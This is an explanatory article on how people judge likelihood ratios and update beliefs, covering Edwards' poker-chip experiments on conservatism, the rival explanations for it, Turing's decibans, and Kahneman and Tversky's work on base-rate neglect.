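# Can people judge likelihood ratios? Conservatism, base-rate neglect and stated updates

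## What is a likelihood ratio, and why ask people for one?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help to choose between the two. The further the ratio is from 1, the better the evidence separates them, a property psychologists call diagnosticity. Codebreakers, doctors and forensic scientists use likelihood ratios, and they can often calculate one from counts of past cases. Where no such counts exist, someone has to judge the number. Since the 1960s, psychologists have been testing how well people judge evidence of this kind.

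The psychologist Ward Edwards began much of that work. His chapter *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), which dates from 1968, treats a probability as a degree of belief, a number from zero to one for how firmly a person believes a statement. The person is somewhat idealized, because real people's probabilities do not always add up as they should. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The prior often comes from the base rate, the share of cases in a population for which the hypothesis is true. A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so 80% against 20% becomes 4:1.

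In statistics, "likelihood" means the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this usage "unfortunate, but now unavoidable" and gives an example from American death records. Among Americans alive on 1 January 2000, 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6% of those who lived through it. Learning that a randomly chosen person from this group was 75 or older is therefore evidence that he or she died, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is fairly strong evidence, but the probability that a person of that age died is still only 8.2%, because fewer than 1% of all Americans died that year.

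### The rule for updating

The rule that leads from prior to posterior is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. It is shortest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence affects the comparison of two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states.

The standard exercise in this field comes from Edwards' chapter. One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draws twelve chips from it, putting each chip back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to judge how probable it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

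Start with one red chip. Its probability is 0.7 if the bag is mostly red and 0.3 if the bag is mostly blue, so it multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3. A blue chip has the opposite effect and divides the odds by 7/3. Four of the red chips therefore cancel the four blue ones, and four red chips remain:

likelihood ratio = (7/3)⁴ = 2401/81 ≈ 29.6

The coin toss makes the prior odds 1:1, so the posterior odds are 29.6:1, and the probability of the mostly red bag is 29.6/30.6, or about 97%. Most people find this surprisingly high. The likelihood ratio also depends only on the surplus of red chips over blue, which seems odd. A sample of 104 red chips and 100 blue ones would have the same ratio as this one, though it looks like a draw from a bag that is half red and half blue.

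The twelve chips have a likelihood ratio of 29.6 whatever the prior, but the probability that the bag is mostly red depends on the prior. If only one bag in five were mostly red, the prior odds would be 1:4, the posterior odds about 7.4:1 and the probability 88%. If only one in a hundred were, the probability would be 23%.

Multiplication is awkward to do in the head, but taking logarithms turns it into addition. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing used this form to break ciphers. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, he called Bayes' theorem the "factor principle" and measured evidence in decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of 10, about 1.26. In Edwards' exercise, a red chip adds 3.7 decibans, a blue one subtracts 3.7, and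 the twelve chips together add 14.7.

Turing's own example was a man who may have died of heart failure, with statistics he described as "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1:4, or minus 6 decibans. The man died in his bed, which is true of two-thirds of men who die of heart failure and a quarter of other men, so this adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6), which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20), which adds 10. The total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16:1 in favour of heart failure.

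On this scale, a given piece of evidence is a step of the same length wherever one starts. Ten decibans turn odds of 1:1 into 10:1 and odds of 100:1 into 1000:1. As probabilities, these equal steps look very different, because the first goes from 50% to 91% and the second from 99% to 99.9%. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought the scale suited the human mind. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) wrote that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that intuition can directly perceive. That is a bold claim, since one deciban moves an even chance only to about 56%, and Good offered no measurements for it. He also expected the unit to improve the judgment of doctors and lawyers in time.

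### Three things to ask a person

Someone who has just watched the twelve draws could be asked any of three questions. The first is how probable the draws were if the bag is mostly red, and how probable if it is mostly blue. The answers are two likelihoods. The second is how many times more probable the draws were from one bag than from the other. The answer is a likelihood ratio. The third is how sure the person now is that the bag is mostly red. The answer is a posterior. Simple arithmetic connects the three, but for a person they are different tasks, and the answers may not be consistent.

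Likelihoods are a poor thing to ask people for because, even with the chips, they depend on how the evidence is described. The chance of getting eight reds in twelve draws is about 23% from the mostly red bag and 0.8% from the mostly blue one. The chance of getting those twelve chips in the exact order in which they came out is under 0.05% from the mostly red bag and smaller still from the mostly blue one. The ratio of the two bags' likelihoods is 29.6 under both descriptions.

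*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an intelligence exercise that Edwards's team built for the US Air Force. The team invented 777 news items and sensor reports from an imaginary world of 1975. Six of the experimenters tried to estimate the probability of each item under hypotheses such as a Russian attack on Europe, but they could not do it. One item was about a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Changing "flowers" to "edelweiss" makes the item much less probable under every hypothesis, but has no bearing on war or peace. The irrelevant detail cancels in a ratio of two such probabilities, so the team asked for ratios instead. Their subjects first had to decide whether an item was more likely if a particular war was coming or if peace would continue, and then how many times more likely. They also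 had to ignore how probable the war itself was, which took some teaching.

A stated likelihood ratio is the number a person gives in reply to this kind of question. An implied likelihood ratio can be calculated for someone who was never asked for one, by dividing their posterior odds by their prior odds. Someone who starts at even odds between the two bags and ends at 75%, which is about what most people answer intuitively, has an implied ratio of 3. The correct ratio is 29.6.

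The implied ratio shows how far the person moved, which can have several causes. The person whose implied ratio was 3 may think the chips are weak evidence, or may judge each chip correctly but combine them badly. Neglecting the prior also distorts the ratio. Suppose a hypothesis has prior odds of 1:99, the evidence has a true ratio of 10, and someone who ignores the prior gives a posterior of 90%. The implied ratio is 9 divided by 1/99, or 891, even if that person would have said "about ten" when asked how strong the evidence was. Experiments that collect only posteriors cannot separate these errors without further assumptions. Asking for a ratio at least gets the person's judgment of how strong the evidence is.

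### Why people want the ratio by itself

Edwards wanted people to give likelihood ratios so that a machine could combine them. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argue for sharing them in conversation. They point out that two people who disagree about a probability tend to split the difference, even though the right answer is sometimes more extreme than either person's estimate.

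In their example, Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start out 80% sure that it is, and both know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and updates to a 65% chance that the coin is unfair. James gets four heads and a tail and updates to 39%. The average of their estimates is 52%, but together they have seen nine heads and one tail, which makes the correct probability 83%.

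Jane and James can easily combine their evidence if they exchange likelihood ratios. Jane's flips are about 7.5 times as probable with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James's are 2.5 times as probable. The product is about 19, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1:4 gives odds close to 5:1 in favour of an unfair coin. Multiplying their posterior odds instead would wrongly count the prior twice, because each posterior already includes it, giving a probability of about 55% that the coin is unfair.

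The same applies to opinions about people. Suppose A thinks a colleague, Jack, is brilliant, while B thinks he is good but not exceptional. If B has worked with Jack for years, A should think less of Jack. If B has met Jack once, was impressed, and is holding back only because most people are not brilliant, A should think more of him. B's posterior is the same in both cases, so A needs B's likelihood ratio to know which way to update.

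Jane and James share a prior, so in principle each could calculate the other's implied ratio from the other's posterior. But people who argue about real questions rarely know one another's priors. A stated ratio is useful to them because a listener can apply it to any prior. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes how this suits English-speaking courts. The forensic expert reports a likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury, who have heard the rest of the case, supply the prior odds, so the expert doesn't need a view on guilt.

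### Where priors and other evidence get back in

Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the ratios must come from independent evidence. As Turing spelled out, the items of evidence have to be independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the hypothesis is that both coins landed heads. Each sees heads. That observation is certain if the hypothesis is true and has a probability of 1/3 if it is false, so each person reports a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios by the prior odds of 1:3 gives a probability of 75%, but the correct answer is 100%, since both coins landed heads. The calculation fails because, although the tosses don't affect each other, if the hypothesis is false then one person seeing heads means the other must have seen tails.

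Multiplying separately stated likelihood ratios can make the combined evidence look too weak. In Edwards' example of a murder, the suspect is left-handed and the blow came from behind and to the left. Either fact alone means little, but together they mean a good deal, and ratios stated separately for each fact would not capture that. When two reports trace back to one source, multiplying makes the evidence look too strong, because the listener counts the same fact twice.

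A less obvious difficulty arises when the rival hypothesis is "the bag is not mostly red" rather than "the bag is mostly blue". "Not mostly red" does not fix the probability of each draw until someone lists what else the bag might be. Suppose it might also hold equal numbers of red and blue chips. Against that bag alone, the eight reds and four blues have a ratio of only 1.9. Against "not mostly red", the ratio depends on how probable each alternative was before the draws: about 12 if the mostly blue bag was nine times as probable as the even one, and 3.6 if the two were equally probable. The ratio was supposed to be free of priors, but here it depends on them. Edwards had to teach his subjects this about the hypothesis "some other major conflict", and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on inductive logic concludes that likelihoods for a rival made up of all the theories nobody has yet thought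 of will almost never have a definite value. Two people can therefore disagree about a ratio because they have different rivals in mind, even if neither has misjudged the evidence.

So the case for sharing ratios is sound for coins and chips, where everyone can agree on the likelihoods because the chances are known. Elsewhere the ratio is itself an opinion. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) raises this objection to having experts testify in ratios, a practice with growing support, most of all in Europe. It argues that the ratio depends on the expert's personal choices and that the court should learn how much. In a starker example, Edwards thought someone would have to judge how probable it is that Russia would have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour, because no calculation would settle it.

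A judgment of that sort is also hard to check. Forecasters who give many events a 70% chance can find out whether about 70% of them happened. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a later post in the same spirit as Salamon and Rayhawk's, proposes a calibration game for likelihood ratios, but a one-off piece of evidence has no known correct ratio to check an answer against. Edwards was careful to call it a hypothesis that people can learn to estimate these quantities well enough to base decisions on them. The easiest way to begin testing that hypothesis is with bags of poker chips, where the right answer is known.

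## Do people change their minds too little when evidence arrives?

The usual answer to the twelve-chip exercise, 70 or 75%, falls well short of the correct 97%. An answer of 70% is odds of 7:3, which is what a single red chip justifies. The sample has four more red chips than blue, so people who answer 70% have moved in the right direction but, in decibans, only a quarter as far as they should. Psychologists call this conservatism. As a rule of thumb, Edwards said that people need two to five observations to move as far as one observation should take them.

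### The experiments with bags of chips

Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, describes a first experiment at the University of Michigan in which students watched an imitation radar display. They judged whether the activity on it was enemy, friendly, a meteor or an enemy diversion, using 48 probabilities that were in front of them. They underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones, and nobody came near the certainty that the evidence justified. Because 48 numbers are a lot to handle, Edwards's team looked for the easiest version of the task it could devise, and chose one with two kinds of bag and two colours of chip.

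Five undergraduates took part in the first chip experiment. The experimenter chose a bag from a set of ten and told the student how many of the ten were mostly red. The student also knew whether the bags held 70 chips of one colour and 30 of the other, or 60 and 40. The experimenter then drew twenty chips one at a time, and after each chip the student gave a new probability. Each student did this for 24 sequences and was never told how accurate the answers were.

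The answers were less conservative than in the radar task, but still far too cautious. When the correct probability was above 99.9% (odds above 999:1), the students said 80 to 90% (odds of 4:1 to 9:1). With a 70–30 bag and even prior odds, a surplus of nine chips is enough to exceed 99.9%.

They were also wrong in a very regular way. Edwards's team could describe most of the students with one number, an exponent k:

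implied likelihood ratio = (true likelihood ratio)ᵏ

On a logarithmic scale, k is the fraction of the correct distance that a person moves, so it is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' theorem and 0 for someone who never moves. The person who answers 70% to the twelve chips has a k of 0.25. Put another way, people act as if the bags were closer to half and half than they are. One student answered for a 70–30 bag as Bayes' theorem would for a bag with between 51 and 55 chips of the main colour. Edwards's team thought the formula was far too crude to be a plausible account of how anyone thinks, but it fitted the data about as well as anything could.

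*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on this. The first varied the priors, the number of chips and the make-up of the bags. The priors made no difference to how conservative people were. The number of chips didn't either, in that people's estimates moved by about the same fraction of the correct amount early and late in a sequence. But people were less conservative when the make-up of the bags made each chip less diagnostic. Edwards's five students had shown almost no difference between 70–30 and 60–40 bags, and his team suspected that mixing the two in random order had hidden the effect.

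In the second experiment, people learned more and differed less from one another when they were paid for accuracy. The payment rule that brought answers closest to Bayes' theorem paid in direct proportion to the probability a person had given to the correct bag. This rule encourages exaggeration, because someone who is 80% sure earns most on average by answering 100%, and Phillips and Edwards did find a good deal of overestimation. So the closeness to Bayes' theorem is weak evidence that payment improved anyone's beliefs.

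The third experiment varied the form of the answer, because people might hold back as a probability nears its limit of 100%, whereas odds have no upper limit. Answers were closest to Bayes' theorem when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale, but the improvement was modest, judging by an early version that Edwards reported in 1965. In that version, fifteen students saw the same chips. Five gave probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, five spoke their odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The washer group answered as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45, the speakers as if they were 56–44, and the pointer group as if they were 57–43. Individuals varied much more than groups, with k ranging from 0.17 to 0.76 in the pointer group.

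The students in that experiment also worked with 60–40 bags, but Edwards's team discarded those answers. Seven of the ten people giving odds had reported the ratio of red to blue chips in the sample. With eight reds and four blues, that habit gives 2:1, or 67%, which is suspiciously close to the usual answer to the twelve-chip exercise. A person who does this has answered a question about the sample instead of the one about the bag. That is a different mistake from updating too little, but it looks like conservatism when the answers are averaged with everyone else's.

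Conservatism is not in much doubt, and *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) describes it as widely replicated across many situations. Edwards's early work found an exception: people updated too much when the evidence was almost worthless. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers disagreed about why people update too little when the evidence is good. More recent explanations, based on noise and on people's uncertainty about their own calculations, try to explain both errors.

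### What is at stake in the explanation

If people judge each chip correctly but combine the chips badly, the error is misaggregation. Their likelihood ratios for single pieces of evidence would be sound, and someone else could collect and multiply them. If people instead combine the evidence well but underestimate the strength of each piece, the error is misperception. Their ratios would be too close to 1, and a computer that multiplied them would reproduce the error.

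Two other explanations don't assume that people reason badly. People may believe the right thing but avoid stating large numbers, which psychologists call a response bias. In that case, their stated ratios are reliable for modest evidence but too small for strong evidence. Or people may distrust the experimenter. Their ratios are then sensible, but they measure the strength of the experimenter's report of the chip, which is weaker evidence than the chip itself.

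The explanations make different predictions about the first piece of evidence, very diagnostic evidence, and what happens when the odds are already long.

| Explanation | First piece of evidence, from even odds | Same evidence when the odds are already long | One very diagnostic piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Too small a change | Same shortfall as at even odds | Too small a change |
| Misaggregation | Correct, since there is nothing to combine | Too small a change | Correct if it comes first |
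| Response bias | Correct if the evidence is modest | Too small a change, and worse as the odds grow | Too small a change, even if it comes first |
| Distrust | Too small a change | Same shortfall as at even odds | Too small a change |

### Do people misjudge the single chip?

Misperception is a slightly strange idea in the poker-chip experiments, because the experimenter has told people that a red chip has a probability of 0.7 from one bag and 0.3 from the other, though people can know those figures without having a feel for what they imply. The psychologist Lee Roy Beach was the main advocate of misperception, and Du Charme (1969) reviewed the evidence for it in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*.

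Much of that evidence comes from asking people for a sampling distribution. A person says how often a sample of twelve chips from the mostly red bag would contain no reds, one red, two reds and so on. Such samples cluster around eight or nine reds, but people's distributions are too flat, giving too much probability to samples that should be rare. Suppose someone thinks that eight reds in twelve would come up 20% of the time from the mostly red bag and 5% of the time from the mostly blue one. The true figures are 23% and 0.8%. This person's likelihood ratio for the sample is 4 instead of 29.6, and applying Bayes' theorem correctly to that ratio gives a posterior of 80%.

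Real subjects behaved much like this. Their posteriors were roughly what Bayes' theorem gives for their own flat distributions, and became more accurate as those distributions did. This seems to strongly support misperception.

Edwards reasonably objected that to say how often twelve draws will produce eight reds, a person has to combine twelve separate chances, and the misperception account assumes that people combine evidence correctly. On his reading, the experiments show that people are equally conservative whether they combine chips to judge how probable a sample is or to judge which bag it came from. A fair test has to have people judge a single chip, because someone who understands one chip perfectly could still get the twelve-chip figure badly wrong.

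Edwards also described an unpublished study in which H. C. A. Dale let people choose their own values for the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. They were still conservative. If people had been conservative only because they privately disagreed with the displayed figures, using their own should have eliminated the effect. Misperception could still play a part, since people might write down one number and act on another.

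The case weakened further in the 1970s. Wheeler and Edwards, in *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, compared misperception, misaggregation and response bias as explanations in a single project. Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, wrote that the project showed fairly convincingly that misperception played little part, if any. Wheeler and Edwards themselves concluded, less categorically than their title suggests, that all three probably contribute.

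### Do people combine the chips badly?

Edwards thought misaggregation was a major cause of conservatism and probably the main one. Researchers can test this by asking people for a likelihood ratio for each item and for their overall odds, then comparing those odds with the odds calculated from the separate ratios using Bayes' theorem. Du Charme listed several studies that had done this, including an experiment by Lawrence Phillips with pairs of letters and others in settings from simulated military intelligence to medical diagnosis. In all of them, the calculated odds were better than the odds people reached on their own. Du Charme called the agreement among these studies impressive, although he went on to argue for a different explanation.

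In a chapter of Edwards' 1966 report, Phillips pointed out that several studies of this kind had no undisputed correct answer, which makes it hard to say which estimates were better. In one, nurses judged the possible conditions of patients after surgery. Multiplying their separate ratios gave much more extreme odds than the nurses gave when asked for the overall probability. Nobody knew the right odds, so the gap could have come from misaggregation or from separate ratios that were too extreme.

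Eils and colleagues did know the right answer. They used sticks painted part yellow and part blue, supposedly drawn from one of two populations that differed in how yellow their sticks were. The amount of yellow varied from stick to stick, so a mostly yellow stick might be strong or weak evidence. Of the ninety students who took part, some gave a likelihood ratio for each stick by itself. Others saw up to four sticks, added one at a time, and said how certain they were based on all the sticks together.

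Eils and colleagues scored the answers by fitting a line for each person that related the logarithm of the person's figure to the logarithm of the correct figure. A slope of 1 is correct and a slope below 1 is conservative. The average slope was 0.37 for judgments of the total and 1.36 for judgments of single sticks. Roughly speaking, if the evidence was worth 10:1, people would answer about 2.3:1 when judging the total and about 23:1 when judging one stick.

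This is very hard to reconcile with the misperception explanation, under which people should underrate each piece of evidence, because they overrated it. It also means that "sound" overstates the accuracy of the single ratios, which were closer to the truth than the totals but erred in the opposite direction.

A third group of students gave the average certainty of the sticks in front of them. An average lies within the range of the single-stick values, so it never requires a huge number, and the experimenters could multiply it by the number of sticks to recover the total. These answers had a slope of 1.37, almost the same as for single sticks. This could be because averaging evidence comes naturally to people and adding it up doesn't, which would point to misaggregation, or because giving an average spares them from naming large odds, which would point to response bias. Eils and colleagues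 acknowledged that their experiments could not separate the two explanations.

### Do people avoid large numbers?

Du Charme objected that neither misperception nor misaggregation explained enough. Misjudging evidence, or combining it badly, could just as well make people's updates too large as too small. Neither idea explains why people do worse with more diagnostic chips. Several experimenters had also noticed that people's response to the first item in a sequence was nearly correct. Misaggregation can explain this, since the prior odds in those experiments were always 1:1 and multiplying by 1 is easy, but misperception can't, because there's no reason why someone should judge the first chip more accurately than the second.

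A reluctance to name extreme odds would account for all of it. The correct odds are rarely extreme after the first item, but often are after diagnostic items. Du Charme also pointed to three experiments in which people gave a range or a whole distribution for the proportion of chips in a bag, instead of a single probability. Their answers were close to correct or too confident. But this support is less consistent than he suggested. In one of Edwards's earlier experiments, people gave ranges for the mean of a set of numbers, and in seven cases out of ten they narrowed the ranges too slowly as more numbers came in.

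Du Charme tested the idea with heights. American men averaged 68.2 inches and women 63.0, with the same spread. Twenty-six male students saw a series of heights, all from men or all from women, and gave the odds on which group the heights came from. They answered with a lever on a logarithmic scale that went up to 1,000,000:1. A typical height multiplied the odds by about 7.4, so the correct odds grew quickly.

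Du Charme concluded that the students revised their odds correctly when the correct odds were within about 10:1 in either direction, and by too little beyond that. After one series of seven heights, the correct odds were about 6.4 million to one and the median answer was 45:1. But answers were also too low at much smaller odds. The median answers were 3.5:1 and 4:1 in two series where the correct odds were about 5:1, and 4:1 and 5:1 in two others where the correct odds were a little over 10:1. The shortfall grows gradually rather than starting at 10:1.

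The most telling evidence against misaggregation comes from single heights. One height with a likelihood ratio of about 7,700:1 drew a median answer of 40:1. The prior odds were even, so people had nothing to combine it with, yet they fell as far short as they did after several ordinary heights. They had little trouble with several weak heights when the total stayed modest. The shortfall therefore depended on how far the evidence should have moved people rather than on the number of heights, and misaggregation does not predict that.

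Du Charme also arranged for the same height to appear at different points in a series. Its implied likelihood ratio was 1.47 times as large when the odds were near even as when they were already long. If people judged evidence the same way throughout, the ratio would have been the same at both points. The difference compounds with each new height. Du Charme calculated that if one person keeps revising the odds past 10:1 while a computer multiplies another person's ratios, the computer's odds will be ten times as long after six more heights.

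In another series, the correct odds rose to 100:1 in favor of one group and then returned to even. If people cling to their first impression, their final answers should have clearly favored that group. Instead, people raised their odds and then lowered them most of the way back, to an average of 1.9:1, which was not reliably different from even.

Then Du Charme changed the prior odds by putting more chips of one colour in the bag from which the experimenter picked the group. Students who started from prior odds of 10:1 revised nearly correctly up to about 100:1, and those who started from 100:1 revised well almost to 1,000:1. This is a problem for the simple version of response bias, because fear of large numbers alone can't explain why people refuse to say 100:1 in one part of an experiment but say nearly 1,000:1 in another.

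Misaggregation doesn't explain this any better. When the prior odds were 10:1 or 100:1, people had to combine the first height with those odds, which takes more than multiplying by 1, yet their first revision was still often close to correct.

Du Charme saw two possible explanations for the result. People may be reluctant to state odds far from those the experimenter gave them. Or they may be able to absorb only a limited amount of evidence, up to a combined likelihood ratio of about 6, after which each new item has less effect than it should. He leaned towards the first explanation, partly because of what the students told him afterwards, but admitted that the choice was tentative. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use people's stated odds, because under the first explanation the odds understate how far people's beliefs have moved, while under the second the beliefs themselves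 have moved too little.

A second experiment, with 29 students, replaced men and women with imaginary species of fish. Some pairs of species were easy to tell apart by length and others were hard. The curves looked much the same in every case, so their shape was not due to the students' familiarity with heights or to the size of the numbers they expected to give.

But Du Charme's curve does not match what Phillips and Edwards found with chips. If people answer well at first and fall further behind as the odds grow, the fraction of the correct distance they move should shrink over a sequence. With heights, it fell from about 0.8 or 0.9 at true odds of 5:1 to about 0.24 at 6.4 million to one. With chips it stayed roughly constant, and Edwards's students were already well short at small surpluses. Response bias therefore explains the effect of diagnosticity in Phillips and Edwards's results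 but not the constant shortfall. Du Charme suggested repeating the work with chips and with probabilities in place of odds. Eils and colleagues also credit Wheeler and Edwards with refuting some of his findings. Eils and colleagues' own results with sticks are further evidence against him, because a strong dislike of large numbers should have lowered the single ratios at least a little, and it's hard to see any sign of that in a slope of 1.36.

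### Do people distrust the experimenter?

The explanations so far all assume that people make a mistake, if only in choosing a number. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that people may be updating correctly. Bayes' theorem requires a smaller change in belief when the evidence comes from a less reliable source, and participants in these experiments may doubt the psychologist who tells them that the chips are drawn at random.

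Students who doubted that the draws were genuine would often have been right. Corner and colleagues describe experimenters who could tell the colours apart by touch and choose which one to produce. In Edwards's experiment with the washers and pegs, the experimenter had drawn and recorded the sequences ahead of time, then pretended to draw them from the bag.

Such doubts lower the likelihood ratio of each chip. Suppose that, with probability r, the chip on display has the colour a fair draw would have produced, and otherwise it has the other colour. The probability of seeing a red chip when the bag is mostly red is then 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). With r at 0.6, the value Corner and colleagues used, that probability is 0.54 for the mostly red bag and 0.46 for the mostly blue one, so a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.17 instead of 2.33. After ten red chips in a row, the doubtful observer reaches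 odds of about 5:1 (83%) that the bag is mostly red, while someone who trusts the draws reaches about 4,800:1.

Corner and colleagues simulated this and reproduced two of Phillips and Edwards's findings. The simulated observer made the same fraction of the correct update however many chips were drawn, and was more conservative with 70–30 bags than with 60–40 bags. The first match is a real strength, because response bias does not explain that finding. The second is weak evidence, because with these settings the fractions are 0.19 for the 70–30 bag and 0.20 for the 60–40 bag, a difference that an experiment with people could easily miss.

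The amount of distrust required is also a problem. For a 70–30 bag to behave like a 55–45 one, as it did for the people sharing out washers, r has to be 0.625. They would have to think that the chip in front of them had the wrong colour three times in eight. Corner and colleagues insist that they mean only the ordinary reserve of someone who knows they are in an experiment, not active suspicion. That might produce some conservatism, but it seems unlikely to produce this much.

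Distrust of any strength explains other results poorly. A person who doubts the source should discount the first item as heavily as the rest, yet in the height experiments the first revision was close to correct when the evidence was modest. Doubt should also shrink the ratio people give for a single stick, but Eils and colleagues found those ratios too large. If distrust were the explanation, it should make no difference whether people answer in odds or in probabilities, but it does. Corner and colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which Lola Lopes brought people closer to Bayes' theorem just by having them say first whether an item counted for or against a hypothesis, and then how strongly. It's hard to see why that would make anyone trust the experimenter more.

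Corner and colleagues propose a direct test in which people draw the chips themselves, to see whether conservatism goes away. They also cite a 1994 review in which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu accepted that conservatism is fairly robust but concluded that nobody had definitively identified its source.

### A recent return to the twelve chips

The question is still open, and psychologists still run versions of Edwards's exercise. *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating* (Sommer and Hemmer, 2024) reports one that uses marbles instead of chips but keeps the 70–30 split and the sample of eight and four. In one condition people see the marbles one by one and revise their answer each time, and in the other they see all twelve at once.

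Sommer and Hemmer think that adjusting a belief to one new marble is a different mental task from judging a whole sample. They propose that the adjustment is fast, roughly Bayesian and hard to put into words, while judging a sample takes deliberate thought. If they are right, conservatism should appear mostly when people judge a whole sample. Their account would be a modern version of the misaggregation explanation that also gives a reason why people misaggregate.

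The new results are preliminary, and the two conditions don't exactly match Edwards's distinction, because a person who sees the marbles one at a time still has to combine each with what came before. Edwards's team had also compared step-by-step and all-at-once presentation in the radar task, and found much the same conservatism in both.

Sommer and Hemmer instead use a statistical model that sorts people into five strategies: following Bayes' theorem, going halfway to the Bayesian answer, staying at the prior, staying near 50%, and answering at random. If some people in a group update correctly and others never move, the group will look moderately conservative on average, even if nobody in it is. The same could be true of the older experiments, since k varied a lot among Edwards's students and many of them were only reporting the ratio of red chips to blue.

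## Do people ignore prior probabilities?

In the experiments with chips and heights, people used the prior odds fairly well but changed their estimates too little in response to the evidence. In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found people making the opposite mistake, changing their estimates a lot in response to weak evidence and hardly using the prior odds. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

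### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the hundred, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

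Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a description like Jack's, but the design makes it unnecessary. Call the ratio R. The posterior odds should be 70/30 × R in one group and 30/70 × R in the other, and dividing the first by the second removes R:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.44

For every description, the odds given by people told there were 70 engineers should be 5.44 times the odds given by people told there were 30. If people told 30 say 50%, people told 70 should say 84%. The average answers were 50% from people told 30 and 55% from people told 70, which differ in odds by a factor of only about 1.2.

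People used the base rate when they had no other information. Asked about a man picked at random, with no description, they answered 70% in one group and 30% in the other. They were also asked about Dick, who was described as 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, so the answers should again have been 70% and 30%, but the median was 50% in both groups.

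The answers about Dick imply likelihood ratios that presumably nobody in either group believed. With 30 engineers in the hundred, an answer of 50% implies that the description favours "engineer" by 7/3, as much as one red chip favours the mostly red bag. With 70 engineers, the same answer implies that the same description favours "lawyer" by 7/3.

### The witness and the taxicab

Kahneman and Tversky also devised the best-known problem in this field. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses a version in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Green?

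The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 4:

posterior odds = 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17

That gives a probability of 12/29, or about 41%, that the cab was Green. The cab was more likely Blue, because Blue cabs are so common that the witness would mistake a Blue cab for Green more often than he would correctly identify a Green one.

Across three studies with 147 people, the median and most common answers were both 80%. Researchers gave about 350 more people variants that changed the order of the facts, the colours and the proportions, and the typical answer was still based only on the witness. This was true even when the witness was right only half the time, which makes his report as uninformative as Dick's description.

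In this problem, people don't have to judge the strength of the evidence because the court's test provides it. An answer of 80% implies a likelihood ratio of about 23, but the person may have neglected the prior rather than overrated the witness.

### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was a mental shortcut they called representativeness, in which people judge the probability that A belongs to class B by how much A resembles B (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974, *Judgment under uncertainty*). Jack resembles an engineer just as much whether there are 30 engineers or 70, so anyone who judges by resemblance will ignore the base rate.

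Their most direct evidence concerns Tom W., a fictional graduate student. A psychologist's sketch from his time in high school described him as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields by how similar Tom was to a typical graduate student in each. Another group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. A third group estimated how many students each field had, and the correlation between these estimates and the likelihood ranking was −0.65. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, a combined field that the third group estimated to be about three times as large.

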